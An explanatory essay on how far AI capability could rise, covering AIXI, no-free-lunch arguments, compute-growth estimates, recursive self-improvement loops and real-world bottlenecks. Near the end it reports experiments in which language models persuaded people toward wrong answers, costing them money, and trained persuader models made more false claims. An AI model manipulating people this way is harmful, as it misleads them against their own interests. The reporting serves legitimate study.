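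On Legg and Hutter's measure, intelligence has a maximum, but no computer can reach it. AIXI would have to know which programs will never produce another digit, and finding that out in every case would solve the halting problem, which no computer can do. Genewein and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that includes Legg and Hutter, explain that a computer can approximate AIXI and do so better with more computing power. But with the simplest methods, steady gains require rapidly growing amounts of computing, because each extra bit of program length doubles the number of programs to try.

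AIXI is also the best only on average. In a single environment, a specialist that starts with the right knowledge can beat it.

### What is wrong with the average

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or more exactly on which universal machine runs the program. Theorists often ignore this, because a fixed-length interpreter can translate one machine's programs for another. But a 100-bit interpreter can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

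Changing the reference machine can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in environment X and 0.2 in environment Y, while another earns 0.2 in X and 0.9 in Y. If X has a 5-bit program and Y a 10-bit one, the first agent scores about four times as much as the second across these two environments. On a machine where the lengths are swapped, the second agent scores about four times as much as the first. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter proved that for any computable agent, however stupid, there is a reference machine on which it scores almost the maximum. Every reference machine therefore gives a highest possible score, but which agents come close to it depends on the machine.

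Even if researchers agree on a machine, an average over all computable worlds may be a poor measure of ability in this one. Environments with very short programs dominate the score, including ones where the reward is the same whatever the agent does. A doctor's skill matters only in worlds complicated enough to contain patients, and these have very little weight. Genewein and colleagues consider counting only tasks of human interest, but strictly excluding all others would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees.

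AIXI also cannot consider that it is a physical object that could break, or that it might meet another AIXI. It considers only computable worlds, and AIXI itself is not computable, so none of those worlds contains an AIXI. In 2025 Meulemans and colleagues extended the theory to agents that are part of their environment and can reason about others like themselves.

### No free lunch

In the 1990s David Wolpert and William Macready proved several "no free lunch" theorems, which seem to rule out general intelligence. They imply that if every possible problem counts equally, all methods do equally well on average. For example, suppose someone sees the first two of three coin tosses and guesses the third. The three tosses can come out in eight ways. Guessing that the second result will repeat is right in four of them, and so is any other strategy, however intelligent the guesser.

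Chollet cited this result in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, to argue that general intelligence does not exist. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute pointed out that if all sequences of coin flips are equally likely, tails is as likely as heads even after a thousand heads in a row. Nobody could learn from experience in such a world, but the real world has patterns.

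Yudkowsky's example is *Laplace's rule of succession*. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it puts the probability of heads on the next toss at

$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

After four heads and no tails, this gives 5/6. On the loss measure used for language models, here in bits (−log₂ *p*), the rule's total loss over 1,000 tosses of a fair coin is only about 4 bits higher than that of always saying 50%. With a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, it is about 150 bits lower.

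The theorems rule out a method that beats every other on all conceivable problems, but one method could still beat another on nearly every problem people face. They also don't apply to Legg and Hutter's score, which gives simple environments more weight than complicated ones. Since the theorems are equally true of mice, people and AIXI, they can't show that human intelligence is close to a maximum.

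### Chollet's ball

Chollet's case for a limit now rests on a different definition. He objects to measuring intelligence by skill, because a programmer can "buy" skill for a machine with enough built-in knowledge or training data. A table listing the best move in every chess position would play perfectly without being able to learn anything. In 2019 he therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in turning experience into new skills. Leaving out some weights, his formula averages

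$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

over a range of tasks. The difficulty of generalising is higher when the test differs more from what the learner has already met.

Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* quotes a series of posts from March 2026 in which Chollet argued that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He said raising it is more like "making the ball rounder" than building a taller tower. Once a ball is nearly round, more polishing hardly changes it. Chollet conceded that smart people are not quite at the optimum, and that machines will have more speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. But he thought people could get most of these advantages from tools.

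He is right that efficiency has an optimum, at least in ideal cases. Solomonoff's method comes close to the fewest mistakes any predictor could guarantee. With the bag of bent coins, nobody who has seen one toss can guess the next correctly more than 68% of the time.

It is much less clear that people are near the optimum. The main evidence is Chollet's ARC test, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, a 2026 reply to Chollet, Alex Towell cites a human score of about 85% and says AI scores much lower. The claim about AI was already out of date, because OpenAI's o3 had scored 87.5% on the first version in December 2024. In a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Chollet calls that version the most basic test of its kind possible, so a good score on it can't show that people are close to the best possible learner.

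A limit on how efficiently a system can learn does not limit its skill to anywhere near the human level. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became better at Go than any person after playing 4.9 million games against itself in three days. A professional who played ten games a day for 40 years would play about 146,000. So the program learned much less efficiently than people do, but still became a much stronger player.

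Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, finds Chollet's idea plausible for some tasks. Terence Tao is extraordinary at mathematics, but Smith doubts that Tao is much better than other thoughtful people at choosing a restaurant, and suspects that nobody could be. Smith adds that AI could still raise output enormously without becoming more intelligent, because companies can run more copies of a model by building more data centres, while the number of human minds depends on birth rates.

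Towell's strongest reply is that notebooks and other tools don't enlarge working memory, so people miss any pattern that appears only when one considers, for example, 500 facts at once.

Suppose a lamp is on whenever an odd number of 500 switches are on, and the switches are set at random. Looking at any seven switches, or even any 499, gives no information about whether the lamp is on. But someone who suspects the rule can check it by going through the switches one at a time and remembering only "odd" or "even". So a person with a small working memory can use some such patterns but may never think to look for them. Chollet's tools help more with using a pattern than with finding it.

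Towell's real example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. The shape depends on interactions among many parts, and people had failed for decades to predict it reliably. But AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that people had worked out by experiment, so on Chollet's definition much of its skill came from data rather than intelligence. It shows that machines can do important things people can't do unaided, but not that they learn more efficiently than people do.

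Towell also claims the no-free-lunch theorem guarantees that human minds are poor at problems evolution did not prepare them for. The theorem can't guarantee this, because it doesn't identify which problems a method fails on. People do very well at some tasks their ancestors never faced, such as algebra.

### What geniuses can show

In his 2017 essay, Chollet also argued that if success at solving problems depended mainly on the brain, people with exceptional IQs would solve problems that everyone else thought unsolvable, and would have taken over the world. They haven't, so he doubted that a superhuman brain would give an AI such power either.

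Yudkowsky replied that human brains are too similar for this comparison to reveal much. Albert Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's, or ten thousand times faster. It probably also lacked any complex new mechanism. If a mechanism needs ten separate genes and half the population has each one, only about one person in a thousand will have them all. Natural selection therefore has little chance to build such a mechanism until most of its parts are common. Yudkowsky compared Chollet's reasoning to concluding that people can't reach the Moon because the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets.

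This is a good answer to the argument from geniuses, because we can't tell from the best of many similar designs what a different design could do. But the answer doesn't show how much better a different design could be, and the gap between chimpanzees and people doesn't guarantee that there is another gap of that size above people.

Yudkowsky accepts that physics limits intelligence, but he argues that having a limit doesn't make something harmless. He notes that a fireproof suit is no protection against a supernova, even though a supernova's temperature is finite.

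### Chalmers and Hutter on an intelligence explosion

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers examined the idea that AI could design better AI, which would design still better AI, and so on. He avoided defining intelligence in general by relying only on some ability that helps in building systems with more of that ability and that correlates with other abilities people care about.

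Chalmers identified three ways the range of possible minds could stop this process. There might be no minds much more intelligent than people. There might be such minds, but people might not be intelligent enough to start a process that leads to them, because a slightly better designer would not produce a correspondingly better successor. Or the process might start and then run into diminishing returns. For example, if the first generation of AI improved on its designer by 10%, the next by 5%, the next by 2.5% and so on, the total improvement would never exceed about 21%.

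Chalmers thought there was little reason to expect human intelligence to be near the limits set by physics and computation, and that it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to them. This is persuasive, because human brains had to evolve to need little energy and be small enough for birth, and these constraints have nothing to do with how intelligent a mind can be. He thought increasing returns were more likely than diminishing ones, since small differences between human designers seem to lead to large differences in what they design. This evidence is weaker, because gains that grow for a few steps may not keep growing. He added that even a limited rise in intelligence could have many of the expected effects if it came with a large rise in speed.

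In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter discusses the difference between intelligence and speed by imagining a society of digital minds living in a virtual world. If someone doubles the computer's speed, the minds think twice as fast, but everything around them also happens twice as fast. They notice no difference unless they look outside the virtual world, where events seem to have slowed down.

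Suppose that these minds design faster computers, and that each doubling of speed takes them a year of their own time. The first doubling takes one year by an outside clock, the second takes six months, the third three months, and so on. Without physical limits, their speed would double infinitely many times within two years. An outside observer would see an explosion, but the minds would experience each year at an ordinary pace. They would not necessarily be any more intelligent at the end, although they would have had much more time to think.

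On Legg and Hutter's measure, the maximum intelligence is AIXI's score. An agent could still improve rapidly until it got close. Speed has no such theoretical maximum, but it does have physical limits. A faster agent is also more capable whenever its surroundings don't speed up too. A faster chess player can consider more moves in a fixed time, and a faster robot can do more planning before it has to catch a ball.

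### What a superintelligence could not do

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that would apply to any superintelligence.

| Source of the limit | What it restricts | Type of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | The speed of signals and computation, the energy that computing takes, and storage | Domain |
| Real time | Experiments that nobody can simulate accurately, such as those on living things or economies | Resource |
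| Handling matter | Some arrangements of matter need too much space or energy, and building the rest takes time and materials | Domain and resource |
| Ignorance | Prediction and control, because knowledge is incomplete and measurements are imprecise | Information |
| Complexity | Finding exact answers to the hardest cases of some problems | Domain |
| Logic | Proving every truth, or telling whether any given program halts | Domain |

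They admit that this list does not make it easy to predict whether a superintelligence could achieve particular things, such as curing ageing, simulating a whole human brain, or restoring the climate and biodiversity to their pre-industrial state. Someone would have to show that one of these requires breaking a limit on the list to rule it out, and would need a workable design or an example in nature to show that it is possible.

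Some hydras, which are tiny freshwater animals, are a partial example for ageing. In laboratories, their death rate hardly rises as they get older. So no law of physics forces every animal to age, but a human body is far more complicated and may be impossible to change in the same way. Real time would also limit the testing of a cure. Directly confirming that a treatment adds 50 years to people's lives would take decades, however intelligent the researchers were. They could save much of that time by finding an early sign in the body that reliably predicts a longer life, but they would need records of how long people with that sign had lived to know it was reliable.

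## How far above human level could AI capability go in practice?

How close AI will get to the limits that apply even to a superintelligence depends on how much computing power AI systems can use, how much that computing improves their abilities, and how far it's possible to outperform trained people at each task. Researchers have made a detailed estimate only of the first.

### How much more computing could there be?

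Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates how much further *effective compute* could grow. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it, so it doubles if a new training method gets the same result from half as many calculations. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, sets aside laws, politics and other human obstacles, and calls its estimate a rough research note.

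| Source of growth | Forethought's reasoning | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Software as efficient as the brain | A human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ calculations, and training GPT-6 would take about 10²⁹ | 5 |
| Software better than the brain | Cleaner data, more study and better algorithms | 4 to 10 |
| Better chips | From 10¹³ calculations per joule to 3 × 10¹⁹, near Landauer's bound | 6 |
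| More chips, powered on Earth | AI's share of electricity grows 100-fold and the energy supply 3,000-fold | 5 |
| More chips, powered from space | All the Sun's output is about a billion times more again | 9 |

The software lines add up to between 9 and 15 orders of magnitude, and Forethought uses the midpoint of 12. Adding chips and production on Earth brings the total to 23, and using all the Sun's energy brings it to 32.

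The weakest line is the one for software better than the brain, which accounts for more than half of the 12. It comes from another paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. In a comment under that paper, one of its authors says they asked various people to guess how large the gains might be, and calls the results "especially speculative".

The comparison with the brain is also uncertain. A figure of 10²⁴ calculations fits a brain that performs 10¹⁵ a second for about 30 years. With Bostrom's upper estimate of 10¹⁷ a second, the gap would shrink from five orders of magnitude to three. The figure for GPT-6 was a guess too, because Forethought wrote before OpenAI released it. The comparison also treats GPT-6 as roughly as capable as a person. If it is more capable, some of the extra computing produced that extra ability, and the brain's lead in efficiency is smaller.

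The estimate for chips assumes that one calculation on 8-bit numbers needs to erase only about ten bits. Today a calculation uses about 10⁻¹³ joules, the energy of a thousand transistor operations by Reilly and Lloyd's figure. So about 4.5 of the 6.5 orders of magnitude (which Forethought rounds to 6) come from reducing the energy per operation, and the other two come from needing ten erasures instead of a thousand operations. Ordinary circuits overwrite many intermediate results, so reaching ten erasures would require a very different design. Forethought expects only about two orders of magnitude from the present kind of chip. Reversible computing could exceed all of these figures.

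The estimated level of production is physically possible, but it would be an extreme goal. People use about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and three thousand times that would be about a third of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year the computing a dollar buys grows 1.5-fold, spending grows 2.5-fold and software efficiency grows threefold. Together these raise effective compute about tenfold a year, which would use up 23 orders of magnitude in 23 years. But spending cannot keep growing at that rate. Four American technology companies together expect about $760 billion of capital spending in 2026, and if that grew 2.5-fold a year, it would exceed the world's present annual output in under six years.

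### What would the computing buy?

Nobody knows how effective compute converts into ability over such a range. Genewein and colleagues describe two possibilities if compute grows exponentially. If each new ability takes ten times as much compute as the last, new abilities arrive at a steady pace. If abilities grow in proportion to compute, they grow exponentially too.

Two scales track how AI capability has grown so far. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that time horizons, mostly on software tasks, have risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, and are doubling about every 3.6 months. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research group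 Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gives Claude Fable 5.2 a record ECI of 174, five points above the previous best and ahead of the earlier trend of about 14 points a year.

Figures in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) imply that each tenfold increase in training compute has added about 15 ECI points. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that every five points doubles the time horizon. If the past relation between compute and ECI scores continued, twelve orders of magnitude from software would add 180 points and double the horizon 36 times, from 27 hours to about two trillion hours, or more than 900 million years of full-time work.

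This number is hard to interpret. A job that size normally consists of many shorter ones, and a model that could do any of those might already be able to do the whole job by running many copies. The relation is also based on a small range of models and could change long before then.

The value of more computing also depends on the task. In noughts and crosses, a trillion times more computing would give no advantage over a careful child, who can already force a draw. In a 3-SAT problem, a computer that tries every combination of on/off settings could handle about 40 more switches in the same time. In weather forecasting, the extra computing could not extend forecasts of individual storms much past two weeks, if that limit is real.

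### When a test runs out of room

A model can answer nearly every question on a benchmark and still have room to improve in the subject it tests. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was largely beyond AI in July 2025, when the best score was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. A much better mathematician could score only 2.4 points higher, even though P versus NP and many other problems were still open.

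A benchmark can also have a ceiling below 100%. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of fixing software, and said in February 2026 that many of the checks it examined rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI says on its page about the benchmark that models had seen some of the problems in training. Faulty checks lower scores and prior exposure raises them, but neither effect is evidence of how capable AI can become.

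A perfect score shows a limit of the domain only if someone has proved that no better performance is possible, as Schaeffer's team did for checkers. Most fields have no such proof, so researchers have to keep writing harder tests. That becomes difficult when the model can answer questions that the test-writers can't. Genewein and colleagues call this the *evaluation problem*, and warn that AI improvement could stall if nobody can reliably tell which of two superhuman systems is better.

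Benchmarks can also overstate a model's ability. In a guest post on Noahpinion in September 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares METR's results with records of real research tasks inside OpenAI. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. Their success rate was 80% at a task length of about 15 minutes, whereas METR estimated that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had the same success rate on its coding tasks at a length of three hours. The two sets of tasks differ, so the twelvefold gap is not a precise measurement, but it is a good reason not to assume that the "27 hours" figure applies to every kind of work.

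### Can AI research keep itself accelerating?

Better software is the fastest way to raise AI capability, because developers can use it immediately without building new hardware. If AI does the research that improves AI, each improvement could speed up the next. But research usually gets harder as researchers, human or AI, use up the easy ideas.

In a simple model, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If the next doubling needs less than twice as much research as the last one, it takes less time and progress accelerates, but if it needs more than twice as much, progress slows down.

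Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that each doubling of language models' efficiency probably takes less than twice as much research as the last. It estimates that efficiency has doubled about every six months, probably faster than research effort has. If research effort doubled every eight months, for example, each doubling of efficiency would take about 1.7 times as much research as the last. If each doubling also doubled the number of AI researchers, and twice as many researchers worked twice as fast, the next doubling would take about five months instead of six, and the one after that a little over four.

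Cunningham and colleagues take both efficiency and research effort to be tripling every year, which puts the world exactly on the boundary if AI did all the research. In practice AI does only part of it, so they ask how much research each gain in ability adds. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first factor is the ratio of the growth rate of software efficiency to that of research effort, and it equals 1 on their figures. The second is the proportional rise in research effort for each extra ECI point. The third is the number of ECI points gained when the natural logarithm of software efficiency rises by one, which is about 6.5. A 1% gain in software efficiency therefore adds about 0.065 points. For that gain to raise research effort by another 1%, each full point must raise it by about 15%.

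To estimate how close this is, the team used a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. The ECI had risen by 16 points since Anthropic launched its coding agent in early 2025, which implies a productivity gain of about 9% per point. At that rate, the loop would return about 0.6% for every 1% put in, so the effect of an improvement would die away.

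Naam estimates that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' main figure implies a factor of only 1.7, but it relies on a fourfold productivity gain that they think is very likely an overestimate. In a METR survey, technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive. If that were the true gain from the same 16 points, the loop would need to be about 3.5 to 7 times stronger, which overlaps with Naam's range. Most of the disagreement may therefore depend on how much one trusts engineers' reports of their own productivity.

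Forethought's more optimistic conclusion partly concerns a future in which AI can do every research task. The loop can be too weak today but become strong enough once research no longer has to wait for a person to approve or repair each step. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the loop to strengthen. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

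Even if AI research were fully automated, limited computing might stop AI from continuing to improve itself. If half of the computing in a training run goes on something AI cannot improve, eliminating the other half only doubles the efficiency of the whole run. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can likewise only double its speed. Research also needs computing for experiments, which took about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Some past improvements helped mainly in larger training runs. If that continues, a fixed stock of chips would eventually stop this self-improvement, however good the software became.

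*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) compares self-improvement to an epidemic, which spreads while each case causes more than one new case. The equivalent of new cases per case is the boost an improvement gives to later research, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. In one example, research gets harder at a rate of 2/(1 − *x*), where *x* is the fraction of the way to the limit of a research approach. If the boost is 5, this ratio starts at 2.5, falls to 1 at 60% of the way, and reaches 0.5 at 80%. Acceleration would therefore end well before the limit, unless someone found a new approach with a higher limit.

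The time each loop takes also matters. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that progress can run away towards infinity only if this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If training and testing a new model always took three months, there could be only four generations a year, however much each one improved on the last.

By late 2026 there was good evidence that AI progress had sped up. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic had made about two years' progress in one year, and guessed that AI's help explained about 80% of the acceleration. But Anthropic had the most useful evidence redacted, so outsiders cannot check the guess. In September, Naam argued that there was no sign of acceleration yet. The November figures from METR and Epoch AI have made that argument out of date, but they don't answer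 his other argument, about the strength of the loop. In Burtsev's model, more money and more chips also speed up progress without changing the reproduction number, so faster progress doesn't show that the loop sustains itself.

### What else does an intelligent system need?

More capable AI need not be much better at everything. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asks what an extra unit of intelligence is worth when other things are in short supply. He lists five things that limit what an intelligent system can do:

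- The outside world has its own speed, so cells grow and machines run no faster for a cleverer observer.
- Some questions need data that nobody has. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict much further ahead.
- Laws, habits and people's unwillingness to change slow things down.
- Physical laws rule some things out altogether.

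Amodei thinks intelligence gets around many of these obstacles over time, for example by designing better experiments. He expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten.

In *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, published in The Korea Times, Gautam Mukunda of Yale argues that AI does best where feedback is fast and clear, as in mathematics and coding, and that the problems left over will be those where intelligence is worth less. He cites the Manhattan Project, which spent 4% of its budget on Los Alamos, where the famous physicists worked, and 80% on the plants that made uranium and plutonium. These figures show that ideas alone would not have produced a bomb, but they don't measure what ideas are worth, because a cheaper way to enrich uranium would also have been an idea.

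The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss this question in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think human limitations matter enough in only a few real-world tasks for AI to far outperform trained people, as it did in chess. They compare AI with teams of people using ordinary software, not with one unaided person. Their two main examples of tasks where AI has little room to outperform people are forecasting events such as elections and persuading people to act against their own interests.

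Mathematics now looks like a large exception. The mathematicians AI overtook in 2026 were highly trained, had computers and could work together. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that mathematics resembles chess, since a machine can check its own work without waiting for results from the real world. Their claim would then still hold for medicine or politics, but not for much of software and engineering design, where automatic tests can check a good part of the work.

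The writer Ajeya Cotra has argued that a vast population of superhuman AIs would probably develop things like molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) finds it plausible that AI could improve that quickly, but doubts the timeline for technology because almost nobody has worked out how hard these technologies are to build. Even with a billion expert workers, one might take a year and another a century.

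Such estimates are possible, at least for some technologies. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. Epoch AI knows of only one public estimate that starts from assumptions about future AI. Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that it could double in size in a matter of weeks. If each doubling took a month, the 300,000-fold growth behind Forethought's figure for production on Earth would take about a year and a half. This calculation covers materials and energy, but not whether people would agree to have the panels on their land.

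Genewein and colleagues list bottlenecks for AI itself and a possible answer to each. Developers may run out of good human text to train on later this decade, but models can produce new data by playing games, running simulations or working on problems with checkable answers. Larger experiments take longer, but better researchers may need fewer of them. If AI research comes to need 18 times as many workers, as chip research did, a company could run 18 times as many copies of a model within hours or weeks, whereas training that many people takes years.

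The most unusual bottleneck Genewein and colleagues describe is the *abstraction barrier*. Most AI systems learn from concepts that people have already put into words, so they may be good at recombining these concepts but unable to form new ones. Genewein and colleagues think a modern model trained on just as much text, but with only the science known before Newton, would be very unlikely to develop general relativity.

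They are probably right, but the example doesn't show a difference between AI and people. No single person with pre-Newtonian knowledge would have succeeded either, and people together needed more than two centuries and many new instruments. A fairer test would also give the model laboratories and time. The proofs of 2026 don't resolve the question, because even the proof of the Riemann hypothesis seems to have combined existing kinds of mathematics. If the barrier is real, it is a limit of the reasoner, and a system that learned directly from experiments might not have it.

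### Is there room above people in persuasion?

Experiments have tested Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about persuasion more directly than most claims about returns to intelligence. Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, paid people to answer quiz questions correctly while a persuader in a chat window argued for a particular answer. The persuader was either a person who earned a bonus for succeeding or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. People chose the answer the model argued for about 68% of the time, compared with about 60% for the human persuaders. When the model argued for wrong answers, people got more questions wrong and earned less, so it persuaded them to act against their own interests, though only small sums were at stake.

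These human persuaders were motivated but not trained. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) made a harder comparison, between GPT-4 and persuasion experts, in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts on polarized U.S. political issues*. GPT-4's messages were about as persuasive as the experts' overall, and more persuasive on some issues. That is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, although GPT-4 was already an old model.

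Size alone seems to add little to a model's persuasiveness, though newer or larger models might still do much better. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues compared 24 models and found that the largest were barely more persuasive than models a tenth the size. Training a model specifically to persuade matters more. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025) tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in Britain and found that such training raised a model's effect by up to 51%, while tailoring its arguments to the individual added little. The most persuasive versions mainly made more factual claims, and more of those claims were false.

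AI has beaten ordinary people at persuasion in short written exchanges, which counts against a broad version of the claim. The version about trained people with tools still stands, because these experiments found no large lead over experts. The experiments also measured opinions and small payments, not whether anyone would give away their savings. A model can have more influence than the best human persuader without being more persuasive, because it can hold a million conversations at once.

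### Which limit comes first?

The table compares five fields by the obstacle that a much more intelligent AI would probably meet first.

| Field | First limit | Room above trained people |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Resource: computing time for the search | Large |
| Chip design | Resource: factories and the time to build and test | Large, up to several orders of magnitude in energy use |
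| Drug development | Information: how human bodies respond | Large in choosing drugs, smaller in testing them |
| Long-range forecasting | Information, then the domain where chaos sets a horizon | Probably small |
| Persuasion | Probably the domain: what a listener will accept | Unclear, small so far against experts |

In mathematics, more computing power allows more attempts, and OpenAI's October model would probably have solved more problems with more attempts. There is no sign that missing axioms prevent AI from solving most of the remaining problems.

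Chip designers can test many ideas in simulation, and physics allows large improvements, but the delay comes after the design stage. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that hardware improvements usually depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. More money can pay for several factories at once, but each one still takes time to build.

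In drug development, the missing knowledge is mostly about what a new molecule does in a living person. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If better reasoning raised the success rate from one in ten to one in two, companies would need two trials per successful drug instead of ten, but each trial would still last until patients got better or worse.

A more effective drug can be tested in a shorter trial, though, because large effects are easier to detect. If 20% of patients die without treatment, researchers need about 6,000 patients in each group to show reliably that a drug cuts this to 18%, but only about 200 if it cuts it to 10%. This partly supports Amodei's optimism, because trials could become much smaller, but they would still need ten years to reveal side effects that take that long to appear.

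The facts that would settle a forecasting question often don't exist yet or haven't been recorded, but better reasoning can still correct mistakes in the odds people give.

Of the five, persuasion has the limit that is hardest to estimate. People can stop reading, distrust the source or want something else, and a better argument may not change that. But nobody has a formula for how persuasive a conversation can be, as engineers do for how efficient an engine can be. A model that had talked with someone for years might also be far more persuasive than one that talks with them for ten minutes in an experiment.
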